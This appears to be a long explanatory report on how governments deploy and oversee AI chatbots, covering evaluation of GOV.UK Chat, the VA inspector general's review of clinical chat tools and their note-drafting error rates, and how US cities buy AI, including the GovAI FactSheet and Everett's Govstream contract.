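The scores may be too high. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 under test. Claude's answers contained on average 16.6 more claims than the reference answers, which were about 500 characters long. For Claude to reach an average F1 of 0.87, the judge must have counted at least 77% of the claims in its answers as supported by the references. That share is surprisingly high, and the judge may have approved claims that the references did not contain. However, Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs by hand and found that the judge mostly agreed with people.

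GDS reported that its assistant scores higher than popular consumer chatbots on government questions. The ODI's test cannot confirm or refute this because it used F1, which gives partial credit, while GDS counts only answers that meet every standard. The models in the ODI's test also could not search the web, as many consumer chatbots can.

The test is more useful for choosing a model. Several small models did about as well as large ones, and the ODI advises governments against committing to one model for years. GDS built its system so that it can change models, and it can use its test sets to compare a new model with the old one on the same questions. *UK government's flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust* (Hersey, 2025) criticised the October pilot for relying entirely on American technology. GDS's lead product manager has since said that the team also tested open-source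 models and chose the model that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed.

### What a small council could copy

GOV.UK Chat does not search council websites, which usually have the answers to residents' questions about bin collections and parking permits. A council that wants an assistant for these questions has to buy or build one, but it could use much of GDS's method.

The cheapest step is to remove outdated pages from the material the assistant searches. Staff who answer the phones can then write 50 common questions with ideal answers. If grading each of the assistant's answers takes five minutes, grading all 50 takes about four hours, and a council could repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. At the same pace, one person would need about three working weeks to grade 1,338 answers.

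Even fewer questions can reveal a pattern if somebody repeats them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading consumer chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many were reliable, but some presented old information as current or applied one British nation's rules to the whole country. A council near the Welsh border could include in its tests a few questions whose answers differ between England and Wales.

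A staged release also takes little more than time and patience. Colleagues could try the assistant first, then a dozen residents, then a larger invited group, and the council could decide after each stage whether to continue. The council can also copy GDS's notices. Before the first question, the app shows three short screens on what the assistant covers, the fact that it can make mistakes and how GDS uses the conversations, and every answer links to its source.

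A council could also use GDS's transparency record as a template and ask its vendor to fill in the same headings, including the model's exact version, the tests and how long the system keeps conversations. The government recommends this kind of record to the wider public sector but does not require it of councils, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a chatbot on a local authority's website as an example of a tool suitable for a record.

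The engineering is much harder to copy. GDS wrote its own search weights, routing and guardrails, and Anthropic's engineers advised it on how to use their models. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also took part in red-teaming. A small council is unlikely to get that much help from a model provider. It would have to rely on its vendor for the engineering and testing, and ask for evidence that the vendor had done them.

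Little information is available on the cost of GOV.UK Chat. Civil servants at GDS built it, according to an earlier answer by the same minister in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The first experiment needed data scientists, software developers, designers, user researchers, a product manager and a delivery manager, but GDS gave no headcount. The assistant now has its own team within GDS's Products and Services programme, according to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, a technical guide. Spending under the heading "Product and Services" came to £15.9 million in 2024–25, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). That figure does not list the assistant separately and predates the app pilot, so it is a poor guide to what GOV.UK Chat cost. But even a tenth of it, about £1.6 million, would be more than most small councils could spend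 on a chatbot.

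## General-purpose chatbots in US veterans' hospitals

The chatbots at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) are used by employees, unlike those in New York and Britain, which answered questions from the public. Some VA employees use chatbots to write medical records. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals and clinics, lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' health information: VA GPT, which the VA built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

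The VA Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the department, began reviewing these tools in October 2025. It published an early warning in January 2026, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It had found that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, and that the teams behind the chat tools had not involved VHA's National Center for Patient Safety. It published its full findings in June as *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

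### From prompt to patient record

To draft a visit note, a clinician can paste a transcript or rough notes into the chat tool and ask for a certain format. The clinician can then edit the draft and copy it into the patient's electronic record. Clinicians can also use the tool's output to support medical decisions. During the review, neither tool could search the web, so their general medical knowledge was not current. VHA has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat.

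The VA cannot measure how often clinicians use general-purpose chatbots for clinical work. The best evidence comes from an app that two VHA employees made for sharing prompts. Inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising patient care and six for other purposes. These prompts show what some clinicians use the tools for, but not how many clinicians do so or how often, because staff chose which prompts to share and any one prompt may have been used many times or never.

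Some news outlets reported that the chatbots had more than 15,000 users. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that this number is not in the inspectors' report and probably comes from adding the active users of two online discussion sites, 10,997 and 4,835. Some people may have used both sites, and people can join a discussion about AI without using it on a patient's record.

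The VA encouraged clinical use by running training sessions on generative AI in health care and giving staff tips on writing prompts, including instructions for clinical documentation with VA GPT. But it did not centrally select or test the prompts, and its guidance on appropriate clinical use was still a draft. VHA's National AI Institute, one of the two teams coordinating this work, had three employees.

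### The White House memo on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. In memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold AI back. It also requires minimum safeguards for high-impact AI.

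AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to government services, and human health and safety. OMB lists uses that it presumes are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. Having a person check the output does not by itself exempt a use.

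The memo sets seven minimum practices. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Minimum practice | What it could mean for a chat tool that drafts visit notes |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Clinicians try the prompts on sample transcripts and count the errors |
| Impact assessment | The hospital writes down the benefits, risks and costs, and a named official accepts the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Staff regularly compare a sample of notes with the transcripts |
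| Training | Users practise finding invented and missing facts |
| Human oversight | A clinician checks and signs every note |
| Remedies or appeals | A patient can ask a person to correct the record |
| Feedback | Clinicians and patients can report problems, and the hospital acts on the reports |

An agency that cannot see a vendor's model or data must still test it. It can send the system questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. A small clinic could do the same, although the memo binds only federal agencies. (OMB has separate rules for buying AI.)

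Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for their high-impact uses, and must stop any use that does not comply. A chief AI officer can issue a written waiver for a requirement, and pilots of limited scale and duration can be exempt.

### Two tools for the same kind of note

The VA applied the safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. According to ExecutiveBiz, the VA began piloting it at ten medical centres in October 2025. The department classed the scribe as high-impact, and the inspectors list all seven practices among the tool's safeguards.

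VA GPT and Copilot Chat got neither the high-impact label nor the safeguards that come with it, even though most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job to the scribe's. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that the VA applied the label to most of the AI uses in its 2025 inventory (215 of 367). The VA listed nothing in the inventory's category for uses that an agency presumed were high-impact but then decided were not.

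OMB's definition depends on how an agency uses a tool's output, but the VA seems to have classified the chat tools by what they were designed for. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors, correctly, that they were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". However, the same chat tool can tidy up a meeting agenda or draft a note about chest pain. Requiring safeguards for every use would burden a lot of harmless work, while exempting the tools entirely leaves the clinical notes untested.

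A hospital can avoid both problems by setting different rules for different tasks. It might let staff use the chatbot freely to rewrite public leaflets, allow it for visit notes only with tested prompts, and forbid requests for a diagnosis. But a chatbot will accept almost any request, so the hospital also needs logs to check whether staff follow the rules, or technical limits to enforce them.

It is debatable whether a draft note meets the definition. If the clinician who saw the patient had already chosen the treatment, the draft was not a basis for that choice. But a colleague who sees the patient later may rely on the note for a dose or an allergy. The VA had accepted that the scribe's note-drafting was high-impact, so it needed a reason to treat the chat tools differently.

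The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to help review interview transcripts and other evidence for their report. They judged that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. VA leaders could make a similar argument about clinicians' use. However, the inspectors used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the source material. The VA had no such process for clinical prompts.

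### The VA leaders' case

VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". In its AI strategy, the VA (2025) estimated that a pilot of VA GPT saved each user about ten hours a month at a cost of $1.25. Delay also has risks, because staff without an approved tool may paste patients' details into a personal chatbot account.

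The leaders also stressed that users are responsible for what they do with the output. After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as support and that staff always made the decisions about care. Charles Worthington, then the VA's AI chief, said in GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities* that AI systems had to pass the same security and privacy review as any other system before handling veterans' data. That review does not establish whether a system's notes are accurate.

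Finally, the leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links, while a chat tool turns its sources into new text. A doctor who opens a search result can see who wrote the page and judge it on that basis. When a chat tool drafts a note, its mistakes appear in the same confident style as the patient's words, and the note goes into the record under the clinician's name. The comparison has some merit when a doctor asks a general medical question, but most of the shared clinical prompts were for other tasks.

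OMB's memo supported the leaders in moving quickly and delegating decisions. It tells agencies to let trained, accountable officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level. But it also calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors concluded that the leaders had not taken account of how staff used the tools. A doctor who checks one note cannot tell from it whether a popular prompt drops allergies from one note in 50. Detecting that kind of error takes someone with access to many notes and the time to compare them.

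### Errors per thousand sentences

The inspectors had no error rates for the VA's own chat tools. They instead cited *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, in which Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested prompts for their own note-writing product. The team ran 18 experiments on the same 25 mock consultations, mostly using a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to write the notes. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

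The inspectors reported a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations major, and an omission rate of 3.5%, with 17% of the omissions major. The two rates have different bases, since a hallucination is a sentence in the note and an omission is a sentence missing from it.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Errors per 1,000 sentences | Major errors per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
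| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 14.7 | 6.5 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 34.5 | 5.8 |

Per 100 notes, there would be about 19 major hallucinations and 64 major omissions. Hallucinations look slightly more common in the last column because their rate is per sentence of the notes, while the rate for omissions is per sentence of the transcripts, which are almost four times as long. A thousand sentences of notes, or about 35 notes, would contain 6.5 major hallucinations and lack 22 important sentences from the transcripts.

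These averages combine results from good and bad prompts. In one experiment, 25 notes had one major hallucination and ten major omissions. In another, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, a step meant to improve precision, and major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. A later prompt produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The VA's clinicians were writing and swapping prompts without any such tests, so their error rates could be well above or below the average.

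Other studies report widely different error rates, partly because they count errors differently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, which puts the inspectors' figure at the bottom of the range. Newer models may hallucinate less but still omit information. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* includes a 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that found hallucinations in two of 100 clinical summaries and omissions in 25.

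Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note, and their best prompts did better than that. In a 2026 VHA study, however, thirty raters who did not know who had written each note scored human notes higher than AI notes for all five standardised visits, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds*. The study compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians using recordings of the visits, as Respiratory Therapy reports.

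### How well clinicians catch the errors

The VA was relying on clinicians to correct the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a test of this safeguard by Biro and colleagues (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct it adequately, according to Epocrates, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, Medical Economics reports. 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe, though doctors may take more care with real patients.

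Clinicians did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, though its only example of an invented fact is a draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted these details, but the least experienced left them in.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from trusting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Rating an image is a different task from editing a note, but the same tendency to trust the machine could affect both.

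When 31 physicians tried out an AI scribe in routine use, 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) went into the record exactly as the scribe had written them (Taylor et al., 2026). The physicians may have read those notes and found nothing to change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that they rated 356 notes for errors and that 19 of these (5.3%) had a significant one.

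Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is absent. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible wording, which can hide what is missing. Human checking is still useful. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those systems mishear words, though, and a misheard word is often easier to spot than an omission because it looks wrong on the page.

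Checking also takes some of the time the tools are supposed to save. In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which would be 90 minutes a day for a doctor with 20 patients. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 16% of the 141 who used AI scribes corrected at most 10% of the documents, while 44% found errors in 10% to 30%.

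A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did. Clinicians could also compare each draft against a short checklist of allergies, doses and follow-up appointments, which would probably help most with omissions.

### Why the safety reports did not mention AI

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system they share with the Defense Health Agency, which runs military health care. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

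The VA's incident reporting system had no category for AI. The VA also couldn't identify which records staff had created with AI, so it couldn't look for patterns in incidents involving them. Suppose a chatbot leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, and a month later another clinician prescribes penicillin. The patient has a reaction, and a nurse reports a medication error. The report will mention AI only if somebody traces the mistake to the note, knows that a chatbot drafted it, and records this. The patient safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a manager might file such an incident under its outcome and never identify the chatbot's role.

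Dividing 3 by the number of reports, the same rule that gave a limit on jailbreaks of GOV.UK Chat, gives an upper limit of one in 60,000 on how often reports mention AI. This doesn't limit how often AI contributes to an error, because a report may not mention AI's role. If chatbots had contributed to 100 of the reported incidents, and each report had a 1% chance of mentioning it, there would still have been a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the search found nothing.

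The lack of search results does not show that the tools caused harm either, and the inspectors did not identify any injured patient. To find out whether the tools caused harm, the VA would need to mark AI-drafted notes when clinicians create them and ask about AI on the report form. A small clinic could do both by adding a line at the foot of each AI-drafted note and a question to its report form. Its own reports could then include near misses, which seldom reach public incident databases.

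### Recommendations and progress

The inspector general made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who heads VHA:

- Review how staff use the chat tools, define the permitted clinical uses, and set out who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should be adapted for the chat tools.
- Build monitoring of AI risks into the patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

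VHA agreed to the first recommendation "in principle" and to the other two outright, with a target of April 2027 for all three. The second recommendation asks only for an evaluation, but VHA also promised guidance that would apply testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training to chat tools in clinical use. The guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use, which could discourage reporting because clinicians who broke the rules would have a reason not to mention the chatbot.

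Before the final report, the patient safety centre gained a seat on VHA's AI assessment subcommittee and planned with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the reporting system. It has also supplied safety information for the launch of new AI tools. The VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026.

The under secretary who signed the plan resigned that month, and the chief AI officer had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times. GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care* names Kimberly McManus as acting chief AI officer. In 2023, McManus co-wrote a VA position paper on language models, which the inspectors cite on the need for "clear guidance and guardrails".

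The VA is expanding its AI scribe. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported in September that the department was seeking a department-wide contract, and ExecutiveBiz describes plans to reach more than 130 medical centres. Clinicians could then do much of their note-drafting in a tool with safeguards, but they would still have reason to use the chat tools for other work, such as summarising a patient's older records.

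## How American cities buy AI and what vendors tell them

The VA built one of its chat tools itself, but few American cities could do the same. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, and five could not develop their own. For such a city, the best time to ask how a tool works is before it signs a contract, while it can still turn the tool down.

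The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Some of the practices they describe have probably changed since 2024, but the purchasing rules behind them are often decades old.

### How AI gets into a city office

The formal way for a city to buy AI is a competitive tender, in which the city publishes a request for proposals and staff score the replies. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. The city then negotiates a contract with the winner, and in some cities the council must approve it.

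A bidding process gives staff time to ask questions, but they may not know which ones to ask. Ordinary software reviews cover security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers tend to assume a program does what its developers intended, so they rarely check how often it is wrong. One city bought a chatbot without considering hallucinations or discussing accuracy with the vendor.

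AI also arrives by routes that skip some or all of these checks.

| Route | How it works | What the city may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive tender | Vendors compete, staff score them, and the winner signs a contract | Questions specific to AI, if the forms predate it |
| Small purchase | An employee pays by government card, below a spending limit | The tender, the contract negotiation and, in some cities, the IT review |
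| Shared contract | The city adopts a contract that another government has already signed | The tender and often the negotiation, so it adds no AI terms of its own |
| Free tool, trial or donation | An employee signs up, or a company or university offers the tool | The same checks as for a small purchase |
| New feature in existing software | The vendor adds AI under a contract already in force | Every check that a new purchase would trigger |

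Cities set spending limits because they use price as a rough measure of risk, one procurement director explained. That is sensible for vehicles and office furniture, but a cheap AI tool can do a lot of damage. For example, one employee used a free transcription service whose vendor could use the recordings, which might have included residents' information, to improve its models.

Cities differ in how much they know about these small purchases. In one city, the IT department often learned of them only afterwards, while another sent even donations through a central review. One interviewee believed their city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had.

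Cities find it hard to refuse AI features added to software they already use. Six interviewees described trouble switching off such features in programs their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but few cities could drop their email or payroll software as easily.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal tender. This is plausible, but it is based on employees' accounts rather than a count of purchases. A reliable count would be difficult because free tools and card purchases often leave no record in the purchasing department.

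### Who can say no

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form, and trained IT staff assess the tool's risks before the city buys it. A low-risk tool might get approval within a day. For a high-risk tool, the city can add requirements such as rules for its use, public reporting and regular monitoring after launch.

A separate review can cover free tools as well as expensive ones, but only if staff submit the review form. One city could be fairly confident of identifying most AI because its purchases went through a single online system. Most of the other cities had less centralised purchasing.

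Reviewers also need the authority to stop a purchase. In one city the council had made the review compulsory, so when a vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary", the IT director rejected the product. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

Interviewees had met some helpful vendors. One disclosed the limitations of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its rules to keep them out of places where they were less accurate. But there were many more stories of vendors who refused requests, including:

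- to say whether the training data contained copyrighted material
- to say whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data
- to break down accuracy by demographic group
- to hand over data the tool had collected on residents or employees
- to let the city opt out of new AI features, or of having its data used for training

Vendors also often refused to give cities access to the model's weights and training data, though most cities could have done little with them. The other refusals are harder to excuse, because a vendor can say whether it trains on a city's data without revealing how its product works.

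Even a full answer can be hard to use. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value but did not know what value counted as good. R-squared measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers a model accounts for. It might be useful for evaluating a tool that forecasts calls to a city helpline, but not for judging a chatbot's written answers.

### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

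San José's privacy staff had also found vendors reluctant to answer questions, and heard the same from other governments. About 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The coalition had more than 150 member agencies by its public launch the following March, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and it has since passed 600. San José is now turning it into an independent non-profit with a $150,000 grant, Macasero reported in The Mercury News.

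The GovAI Coalition's best-known product is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form for vendors to describe what their tool is for, what data it was trained and tested on, how well it performs, and under what conditions it does badly. The form also covers how often the model changes and whether the customer can stay on the old version. This matters to any deployer with a test set, since a new model can make old test results obsolete.

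Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors write on the form. They collected 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

The team scored the sheets on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Two researchers independently scored each sheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects, then settled disagreements by discussion. On training data, one vendor scored 1 for writing that it used "proprietary methods" and met high standards. Another scored 2 for naming the type of data, which was web pages its government customers had published. A score of 3 required specific information about both the data and the training.

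Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting top marks. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark, ten got a 2 and seven got a 3. More than half the sheets (21) gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. No vendor described its performance testing fully enough to score 3, and none reported results on a public dataset, which would have let a city compare products.

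### What "90% accuracy" leaves out

One vendor did report "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a city cannot tell from this how often the tool would be right for its own residents.

A vendor's accuracy figure can mislead a city if the test questions differ from the ones its residents ask. Suppose the vendor tested a chatbot on 80 easy questions about opening hours and 20 hard ones about permits. The chatbot got 78 of the easy ones and 12 of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. In a city whose residents ask equal numbers of each, it would be right only about 79% of the time (the average of 97.5% and 60%). If the city buys it just for permits, the figure is 60%.

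The 90% figure may also exclude unanswered questions, which GDS reported separately for GOV.UK Chat. The vendor might count an answer as accurate if it contains nothing false, even when it omits a deadline. Or the test might predate the current model.

A city can ask the vendor for the test questions, the marking standard, the number of refusals, and the date and model version. It would learn more by trying 50 questions of its own. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before using a vendor's paywalled systems, so a city would need to make this trial a condition of the tender. Staff could ask the tool these questions during the live demonstration, when the vendor would otherwise choose the examples.

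Some vendors answered the question about performance with figures on time saved. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. Such figures help a city decide whether a tool is worth the money, but they don't measure how often it gets facts wrong.

### Why vendors leave things out

Some vendors know the answer but do not want to publish it. Documents a company sends to a government can become public through a records request, and one vendor worried that a competitor would see its answers. Another would not describe its methods because they were its "edge". The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of the form, itself warned that the information might become public. The coalition also runs a searchable registry of completed sheets, which gives vendors a reason to treat the form as an advertisement, and one sheet promised to "revolutionize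 government operations".

Other vendors do not know what data the model was trained on, often because they build on a foundation model through an API and the provider has not told them what data it used or how it licensed that data. Several interviewees suggested adding standard options for the common models, so that a vendor could name the one it uses. This would help a city more than a vague paragraph about "diverse" data, because the city could look up what the provider has published.

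Neither reason fully explains why performance results are missing. A vendor can test its own product without knowing what data the model was trained on, and can publish a score without revealing its prompts. Some vendors may leave out results because a bad score could cost them sales, and others may never have run a proper test. Kuehnert and colleagues did not try to infer vendors' motives from the sheets.

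Vendors outside the coalition may disclose even less, since these 39 chose to take part. But a vendor may tell a buyer things in private that it would not put on a public form.

That possibility is central to the researchers' case for keeping the sheet. One agency employee said that a vendor gave an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question was not a trap. A vague answer can also help the city decide what to ask next. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the city can ask who the reviewers are and what they check. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend the sheet as a starting point, alongside pilots, tests and independent audits. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone.

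This is reasonable advice for a city that has someone to ask follow-up questions. A small city without such a person may file the completed form and treat it as proof that it has vetted the product. The evidence that the sheet starts conversations is also weaker than the evidence that it has gaps. It comes mostly from interviews with people already active in the coalition, and the study did not compare purchases made with and without a sheet.

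The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require vendors to complete fact sheets to win or renew a contract. That would produce more completed fact sheets, but the vendors in this study had completed theirs and still left out the results. A state would also need to specify what vendors must report about performance.

### Everett's contract, clause by clause

A contract can turn a vendor's answers into obligations. In July 2026 Everett, a city of about 110,000 people north of Seattle, approved a two-year agreement with Govstream.ai, a Seattle company that sells AI tools for handling building permits. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) is worth $460,000. Its AI terms cover many of the same topics as a model agreement from the GovAI Coalition, which many of the employees in Johnson's study had borrowed from.

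Suppose the tool wrongly tells a homeowner that a new garage needs no permit. The contract affects what happens next in several ways.

Everett's contract requires Govstream to give the city the means to monitor the tool's accuracy, using measures such as false positive rates, mean squared error and human judgement scores. A false positive rate suits a yes-or-no check, such as whether an application lacks a document, and mean squared error suits numerical predictions. For written advice about garages, Everett would mostly need people to judge the answers. The clause does not set a minimum score, so the city has to decide what is good enough. The city can also audit Govstream's relevant work at no extra cost, and Govstream must keep records for at least seven years after the final payment.

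**Explanations.** The vendor has to explain how the tool produces its output, including the sources of its training data. A vendor whose tool runs on another company's model may be unable to do this. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A more practical clause might require the vendor to name the model and version and pass on whatever the provider has published.

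Govstream must monitor the tool regularly and promptly tell the city about any behaviour that breaks the requirements. This duty to report applies only once a problem has appeared, but a city that wants to rerun its tests needs to know about a new model before the vendor switches to it. A contract clause could require the vendor to give two weeks' notice and access to the new version during that time.

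**Data use.** The terms treat exposure of sensitive information as an AI incident, but a vendor can train on data without exposing it to an outsider. The cities in Johnson's study had standard software agreements that could give them ownership of the data a project collected, yet three interviewees described vendors that would not let the city opt out of training on its data. A clause on training should cover both the vendor and its model provider, and specify whether it still applies after the contract ends.

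**Liability.** The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms* require Govstream to defend the city and cover third-party claims that arise from the vendor's AI services. If the homeowner sues, Govstream may have to pay. The clause does not cover the city's own losses, such as the hours staff spend finding other homeowners who received the same advice. An indemnity only helps if the vendor can pay, so a city buying from a young company should ask about its insurance.

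The city's contract with Govstream counts false information that causes harm or a near miss as an incident, which Govstream must investigate if the city asks. The city can have the feature switched off immediately. If the tool breaks the requirements or Govstream does not promptly resolve an incident, the city gives Govstream 30 days to fix the problem. The remedy could be limiting what the tool does or replacing it with something that uses no AI. After that, Govstream must provide evidence that the tool is ready to return or confirm that it is unsuitable.

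These are strong terms for a small city. After problems appeared, several interviewees in the earlier study regretted how they had negotiated a contract, and one city found that its contract allowed only five support calls. But Everett can use most of its rights only if someone notices the wrong answer about the garage. It also needs staff who can answer permit questions while the tool is off.

Nearby Bellevue has also piloted Govstream's tools. Government Technology's *AI Smart Assistant Gets to Work in City Development Services* describes an assistant that uses the city's development codes and zoning maps to help staff respond to residents. *Bellevue, Washington, Wants Faster Permitting. Can AI Help?* (Kushner, 2025) reports that the city aims to cut enquiries before an application by 30% and halve resubmitted applications. Fewer resubmissions would be the better sign of accuracy, because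 wrong advice tends to lead to applications that need correcting, whereas enquiries could fall because the tool answered people's questions or because they gave up asking.

### Federal rules and AI inventories

Federal agencies have their own purchasing memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. It accompanies M-25-21, the memo on high-impact AI that applied to the VA. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) explains that President Trump had ordered OMB to revise the previous purchasing memo to fit a policy of American dominance in AI.

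M-25-22 covers a purchase from market research to the end of the contract, according to the summary in Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It includes directions on monitoring performance and avoiding lock-in, where leaving a vendor becomes so costly or disruptive that the customer stays. Lock-in could be a serious problem for cities too, since the Federation of American Scientists notes that some government AI contracts last a decade or more. A two-year term like Everett's gives the city an earlier chance to leave.

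The memo is addressed to federal agencies, but cities can borrow from it. Several employees in Johnson's study had modeled their own rules on the Biden administration's AI memo.

Some state and city rules deal with AI that a buyer might not know it is getting. A California clause reproduced in the City of Santa Ana's *Generative AI Disclosure Obligations* requires contractors to tell the state immediately in writing if they intend to supply generative AI. San José's policy requires purchasing staff to ask vendors to disclose any use of AI when they bid. Vendors may also add AI features years after bidding, so the contract needs to require notice of those as well.

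An inventory, a list of the AI an organisation uses, is another way to find such tools. According to the National Law Review, federal agencies must publish one at least once a year, along with the waivers they grant for high-impact AI and their reasons for granting them.

An inventory can miss a tool because whoever compiles it never hears about it. The city employee who thought their city had no AI would have submitted an empty list in good faith. Purchasing records would not have revealed a tool that was free or came with an update to older software. A city could ask each department what it uses and compare the answers with card payments and the AI features switched on in its main software.

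An inventory can also list a tool without showing what people use it for. One line for a general-purpose chatbot like the VA's may cover hundreds of tasks. An inventory organised by task would be more informative, but it would take longer to compile and go out of date faster.

### Buying or building

A city that built its own application through an API would control the system prompt, the search and the logs, but not the model. The main obstacle is staff. Everett is paying an average of $230,000 a year, which might otherwise pay for one or two software developers. GDS needed a team of specialists just for its first experiment. One or two developers could probably build a simple search over a city's permit rules, but they would also have to maintain it, and the service could fail if one of them left. For most small cities, buying is more realistic when a suitable product exists.

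A city can buy an AI product and still do some of the testing itself. In Johnson's study, one city bought a gunshot detection system, and the vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance. City staff devised their own measures. One official preferred that the city do its own evaluations, because vendors could choose which results to report and staff learned from the work.

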